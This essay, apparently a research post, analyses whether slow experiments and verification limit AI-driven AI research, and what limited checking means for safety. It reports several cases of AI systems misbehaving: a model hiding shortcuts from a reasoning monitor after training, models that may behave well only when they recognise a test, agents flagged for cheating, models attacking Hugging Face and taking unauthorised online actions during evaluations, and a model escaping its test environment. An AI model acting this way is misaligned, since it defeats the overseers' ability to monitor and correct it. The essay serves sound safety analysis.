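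The formula may also fail at this scale. Data that cover a twofold change can't show what a thousandfold change would do, and economists use the formula largely because its mathematics is convenient. Forethought uses this to discount the low ceilings, but it's an equally good reason to distrust the high ones. Allowing for all this, the note puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. It defines one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute combines hardware and the efficiency of algorithms.

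### Ideas that work only in large models

Some innovations may show their value only in large models, in which case even careful work on small ones would not find them. Davidson (2026) still considers this a possible limit in *Updates from METR report*. If much algorithmic progress depends on such innovations, it could be far slower whenever companies can't increase the size of their training runs.

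Repeating a large test takes a lot of compute. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100 processors about a month at 40% of their maximum speed. A test with 1% of that compute would still occupy 10,000 processors for about three days. Detecting a gain of half a standard deviation would take 126 such runs, or about a year on the same processors. Researchers can avoid most of that computation if they can reliably predict large-scale results from small runs.

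Recent models weaken the case that progress requires ever larger training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because a company may use large amounts of compute to find an algorithm that then trains a model with relatively little.

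Companies have also begun to publish trends in pretraining loss, which directly measures one part of this progress. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. The loss has fallen over time at both companies. But models learn much of their skill at programming and science during reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss doesn't measure some of the progress that automated research might bring.

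### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The best public figures on AI labour come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than the human staff. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

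The figure of 3.1 measures the agents' running time, not how much useful work they did. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it adds together the time of agents running simultaneously, including those started by other agents. An agent may do much more or much less in an hour than a researcher. If they did the same amount, total labour would be 4.1 times human labour alone. The formula would then give a speed-up of 1.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 2.0 at ρ = 0, a difference far too small to detect with such rough data.

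OpenAI also reports that in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. One would expect this if agents helped researchers run more checks. But the company's compute also grew significantly over the period, so it's unclear how much the agents contributed. The number of experiments per unit of compute would be more useful, ideally with a measure of how often the experiments led to an improvement.

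Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had enough ideas for experiments to keep its processors busy. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and in the training jobs analysed, processor time spent on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Jobs on other models took up about 85% of the freed time. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready, so little capacity sat idle. Idle capacity would have been one sign that checking was not the limit. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, but OpenAI's figures don't measure that. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

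People still guide much of the agents' work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Only a tiny share of the agents' output went to high-level planning, and people chose research priorities and judged which results to pursue. InnovationEval found a similar weakness when agents had to do a whole project alone.

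Agents have also helped with less visible delays. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because few people came. Removing such delays lets researchers start experiments sooner, but it doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs.

Code output can also give a rough idea of how easily coding can replace other research work. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, so they would finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a strict bottleneck outside coding would cap code output like this. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code, well above the twofold cap in this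 example. Either the other work is less of a bottleneck than the example assumes, or much of the extra code is less useful. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

None of these figures measures the overall pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure it, using staff interviews and internal data that METR examined over eleven weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

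The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

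METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. With a = 0.5, that is already the maximum speed-up at ρ = −1.2, the lowest of the economic estimates, so a doubling would count against the most pessimistic views. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion and adds that compute could become a tighter limit later. If the true speed-up is only 1.3, though, it doesn't rule out any of the economic estimates.

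The speed-up found was larger than some well-informed people had expected. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and progress also depends on compute and data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

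METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This bears directly on whether verification limits AI research, but outsiders can't assess it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

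A company can also speed up without entering an explosion. Davidson expects full automation to make research two to three times as fast even if progress doesn't then keep accelerating. After reading METR's report, Davidson became much more confident that full automation would come soon, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

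Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, used to think superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's report on Anthropic, but bases much of his argument on mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years.

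AI systems made these advances without showing much ability to ask important new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want theories that help them understand a subject, and a solved conjecture may be useful mainly because it leads to such a theory. AI companies want models that perform better, even if nobody can explain why a method works. An AI system that keeps combining known ideas could therefore be very valuable to them.

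Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Many researchers had already recognized the value of attention, its central mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, more persistence might have saved those two years.

Hindsight makes this example look easier than it was. In 2015, nobody knew which of many plausible combinations would work, and a tireless researcher would have had to test the others too. The comparison with mathematics has the same weakness. Proofs are easy enough to check that an AI system can try huge numbers of ideas, but in AI research each idea needs its own training runs. AI researchers would have to be much better at predicting which ideas will work, or at testing them on small models, for the same strategy to be practical.

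### Tasks that are easy to check

The other main disagreement is over whether progress on tasks with clear answers will carry over to tasks without them. METR tracks progress on the first kind with a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, the time horizon would reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, around September 2027.

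A system with a 50% success rate needs two attempts per success on average, which is excellent when each attempt is quick to check but less impressive when each check takes days of processor time. If nobody can check the results reliably, the user can't tell which ones are correct.

METR also gave models tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results do not show a fixed limit.

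In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth had too little early data to rule out acceleration. Companies had targeted programming and mathematics, and software can check many of the answers in both. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to verify. If so, the reason may be that reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt.

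Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on capabilities. METR's results are better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would need to measure performance on both kinds of task on a common scale over time.

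In AI research, software can measure whether a change lowers a model's error, but choosing a research direction or designing a good evaluation takes judgement that is much harder to score. Automated research could therefore progress much faster on existing goals while still depending on people to set new ones. Patel would point out that this is also true of much of AI's recent success in mathematics.

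### Practice outside the data centre

Even fully automated AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence in other fields. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most valuable skills need practice in the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects that an AI system that improved itself only against benchmarks would get excellent scores without gaining the abilities those benchmarks are meant to measure.

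Reed considers programming an exception because its records contain the work itself. The internet holds billions of lines of code, along with tests that show whether programs run, but for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. A model can read everything written about negotiating a business deal without seeing how its own offers change what the other side does.

Reed argues that algorithms that need less data would not help with many tasks, because the relevant data don't exist at all. Simulations have a similar problem, because building a good one requires knowing how the real world behaves. No simulation can reliably predict whether customers will want a new product, since their reactions don't exist until they see it.

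A stronger objection is that automated researchers might invent a system that learns new jobs very quickly once deployed outside the data centre. Reed doubts that they could develop and compare such methods without a wide range of real problems to test them on. This is the least certain step in the argument, because people learn unfamiliar jobs using abilities they developed elsewhere, and an AI system trained on enough different simulated tasks might do the same.

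Claude's success in designing proteins fits Reed's view, because it probably depended on a scoring model trained on existing laboratory data. Nobody has a comparable model of how a new drug will affect patients. But Reed's argument applies most strongly to an AI system cut off from the economy, and leading companies already sell their models to businesses and can learn from some of that use. Reed expects companies to do more of this as they move into one industry after another, and doesn't think superintelligence is impossible.

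### What would separate the forecasts

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarizes a discussion in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance above 50%. Erdil, whose forecasts are more cautious than Patel's, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that even a 20% chance calls for serious preparation.

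Near-term progress will do little to show which of them is right. A twofold speed-up is consistent with both the start of an explosion and a sixfold ceiling that companies won't approach until labour has grown much further. The effect of that further growth will be more informative. If a company kept its research compute constant while its AI labour grew from 10 to 1,000 times today's level, the formula with a = 0.5 predicts that the rate of progress would double at ρ = −0.4 but increase tenfold at ρ = 0.

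Companies are unlikely to stop buying processors for an experiment, but they could run a smaller version internally. They could give some teams more agents and others more processors, then compare how many improvements still work in a larger model. To test Reed's argument, they could also measure whether those improvements help with jobs that nobody targeted during training.

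## What limited checking means for safety

Faster AI research leaves less time to check each new model before the next one arrives. Abilities that software can score may then improve quickly while alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, falls behind. Developers who need more checks than they can run may settle for weaker ones and let hidden faults into later models. But slow checks could make AI safer if they delay research long enough for people to oversee it.

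### When alignment is harder to measure

A company can quickly find out whether a model has become better at programming. Alignment failures can be much harder to measure, because they may be rare, take days to appear, or stay hidden during tests.

Suppose a model misleads users in 30% of test conversations, and its developer wants to know whether a new training method halves that rate. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the developer needs about 120 conversations with each version of the model. If the model misleads users once in 100,000 conversations, the developer needs about 4.7 million with each version.

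Running tests in parallel can provide more trials, but it can't shorten the wait for a failure that appears only after three days of work. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, repeating the test may never reveal the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, since models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Alignment research can still move fast when a failure has a good test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on mitigating ten failures that already had public benchmarks. These failures included deception, privacy violations and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly 2 to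 7 billion parameters.

An agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator ran three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score had been closed on each. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A model that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. The evaluator also rejected models that had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

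The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case, their top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

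The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each agent result is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. But being able to make 150 attempts cheaply is an advantage. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model calls, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The training runs add about 75 GPU-hours.

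An earlier Anthropic study also used a problem with a clear score, and its nine agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, for about $18,000.

This kind of search depends on quick checks. Five agents testing 150 methods run about 30 rounds each. If a failure took three days to appear, 30 successive rounds would take three months. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to keep advancing in such cases, but possibly more slowly than capabilities.

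The agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Even a known failure needs several benchmarks, because improvements didn't generalize when the agents optimized for only one. The study therefore answers the worry about uneven progress only for failures that researchers can already measure.

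A trial on a larger model has the same limit. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It is encouraging that a weaker model could improve a stronger one. But the agent was optimizing for that audit, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

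People still have to decide what to measure, and in TASTE the best model was only slightly better than chance at picking the safety proposals that experts preferred. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the failures of each new generation of models from the failures of earlier ones. This forecaster would have few generations to learn from, and the most dangerous failures may be ones no earlier model showed.

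Alignment research has more time as long as AI research depends on people to choose its directions. The danger is greatest for abilities that are easy to score and easy to misuse, such as breaking into computers.

### When developers settle for weaker checks

A developer whose safety tests can't keep up with its new models can delay the models, pay for more tests or accept weaker evidence. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testing catches 80% of them. Then 2% of models pass with a fault, and over ten generations the chance that at least one faulty model passes is 18%. If the developer cuts testing and catches only 60%, the chance rises to 34%. It could be higher still if each model helps to train and test the next, because a faulty model may fail to detect the same fault in its successor.

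Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could mislead developers about a model's safety even without sabotage. In the plan they examine, AI agents do alignment research for a successor, and people rely on that research to judge whether the successor is safe. Much of the research involves judgements that are hard to check. If neither people nor agents notice errors in it, developers may believe they have solved the problem and go ahead with an unsafe model. Finding no solution would be less dangerous, since developers who know they have failed can stop.

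Companies sometimes accept less checking to keep output rising. The software company that He and colleagues studied did this with human code review, and the reduced review caused no obvious harm. But engineers can revert bad code once they notice it, while a fault that a model passes on through training may be harder to trace and remove.

Training can also damage a check that used to work. Companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the reasoning alone would have missed these and counted fewer shortcuts,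 so the model would have appeared to be improving.

Google gives this case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The case shows how a change that seems to make a model safer can leave developers knowing less about what it does. Google found the problem only because it had another way to identify shortcuts, and a company that had dropped its other checks to save time might have missed it. The penalty was an accident, so the case isn't evidence that competition leads companies to weaken their checks.

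OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. He expects "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Low risk on weak evidence

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on how well Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld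 from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reassuring result means little if the method would probably have given the same result for a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model poses a high risk. If an assessment catches 95% of high-risk models and never raises a false alarm, a low rating cuts the chance to about 0.6%. If it catches only 30%, a low rating only cuts the chance to about 7%.

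Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a longer investigation might have found stronger evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

METR raised similar doubts about Anthropic's evidence on automated research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

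A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, and evaluators are running out of tests hard enough to find those limits. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best tests of research ability have also become too easy. It also says the company disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks.

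Neither METR's reviews nor Google's account describes a serious fault that reached a later model because a developer weakened its checks. But METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that such a fault could go unnoticed.

### When slow checks buy time

If progress depends on slow experiments, AI research can't accelerate without limit, whatever companies intend. But the remaining time may still be short. In the formula from the forecasts of research speed, unlimited labour makes progress at most 5.7 times as fast when ρ is −0.4. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about nine weeks. Companies also have strong reasons to make their experiments faster. Slow experiments delay safety research too, which often needs the same processors.

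A company can also deliberately stop work until its safety checks catch up, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then found signs that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability defined in the company's safety rules. Cailian Press's *OpenAI Announces Another Pause in Frontier Model Training?* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it would pause any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls.

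On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, according to *OpenAI Slams On the Brakes* (Liu, 2026). It had resumed some of this work but was still holding its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.

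The restrictions seem to have redirected research more than they reduced it. OpenAI's figures in *Research acceleration* showed that jobs on other models took up most of the processor time freed from Astra-class models, leaving only about 9% of the earlier Astra-class time unfilled. Some of the replacement work may have been safety research, since Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. But experiments on less restricted models can also produce methods that make later models more capable.

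OpenAI was already rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, soon after the pause, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the pause would affect later models. Even a complete two-week stop would delay progress only slightly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% in two weeks. OpenAI began a second halt on its top models on 20 September, after a model escaped its test environment, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report in The Verge.

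Safety checks also use resources after work resumes. Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. With the same processors, OpenAI could therefore do about 83% as much of that work. A competitor that skipped monitoring could use more of its processors for research, and OpenAI's investors were already disappointed by its revenue growth. Some online commentators also suspected that a company could blame a failed training run on safety, which outsiders would find hard to disprove.

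Companies can also change their own rules about when to stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over a new version of Anthropic's safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the change, objects that it abandons a commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks, even if other companies don't slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

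### Limits that depend on safeguards

A shared rule would put a company at less of a disadvantage if it waited. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

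Under such a rule, the time needed to verify safeguards would directly limit how fast capabilities could grow. Companies would also have to verify that their competitors were complying, since a competitor that secretly exceeded a limit could gain a large advantage.

Pachocki suggested the proposal's measure of capability, perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A perplexity of 8 means that a model predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For instance, a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at programming without improving its perplexity.

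Measuring safeguards would be harder still. By Jurkovic and colleagues' standard, Anthropic's evidence couldn't confidently rule out misalignment, so a strict rule would have stopped its July models if they had been at a limit. A looser rule might have let them through because they weren't very capable, but that reasoning wouldn't work for models well beyond human ability, which the proposal is meant to control.

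### How much testing a new model needs

The number of tests needed depends on how rare a failure has to be. To show with 95% confidence that a model causes serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, testers need to run about three million realistic tasks without a failure. If each task took an hour and cost $4, the hourly price of Chen and colleagues' agents, the tests would cost $12 million. Testing separately for ten kinds of failure would cost $120 million.

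The largest AI companies could afford to test a model on three million tasks, but they would also need realistic tasks and a reliable way to judge the results. A widely used model can complete that many tasks soon after its release, so monitoring real use can reveal rare failures sooner, but those failures may have harmed somebody by then.

Companies already test for many kinds of harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation, safeguards against misuse, automated AI research, loss of control and alignment. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and covers six months.

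Outside reviews add to this work. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a team working at that pace could finish four a year. If four companies each released a major model every three months, reviewing all 16 models a year would take four such teams. Each review would be partly out of date by the time it was finished, because time horizons grow by about 60% in eleven weeks at the current doubling rate. Reviewing only what had changed since the previous model would save time, but small changes in training can have large effects, as Google found.

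### Who could supply the tests

Developers have the best access to their models and the most computing power for tests, but also the strongest reasons to accept a reassuring result. Government testers have less to gain from a release. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity evaluation.

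Independent evaluators have begun working inside companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of risks from the AI agents that four participating companies use internally. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Akinai (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. It can still remove confidential information, as it did from METR's November assessment.

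Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has social ties to AI companies, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Evaluators without authority can still find and report problems a company has missed, but they can't stop a release. Kahn reports that Pachocki wants today's voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. That would give reviewers more power, but governments and auditors would still have to find enough qualified people.

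AI systems could do more of the testing. Chen and colleagues propose software that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. In their study, AI monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, and none of those 39 was among the reported methods. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and AI testers may share blind spots with the models they test.

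People could then concentrate on investigating unexpected behaviour, designing new tests and checking random samples of the AI testers' verdicts. Those samples can stay small, so the need for human experts would depend mainly on how often new kinds of failure appeared.
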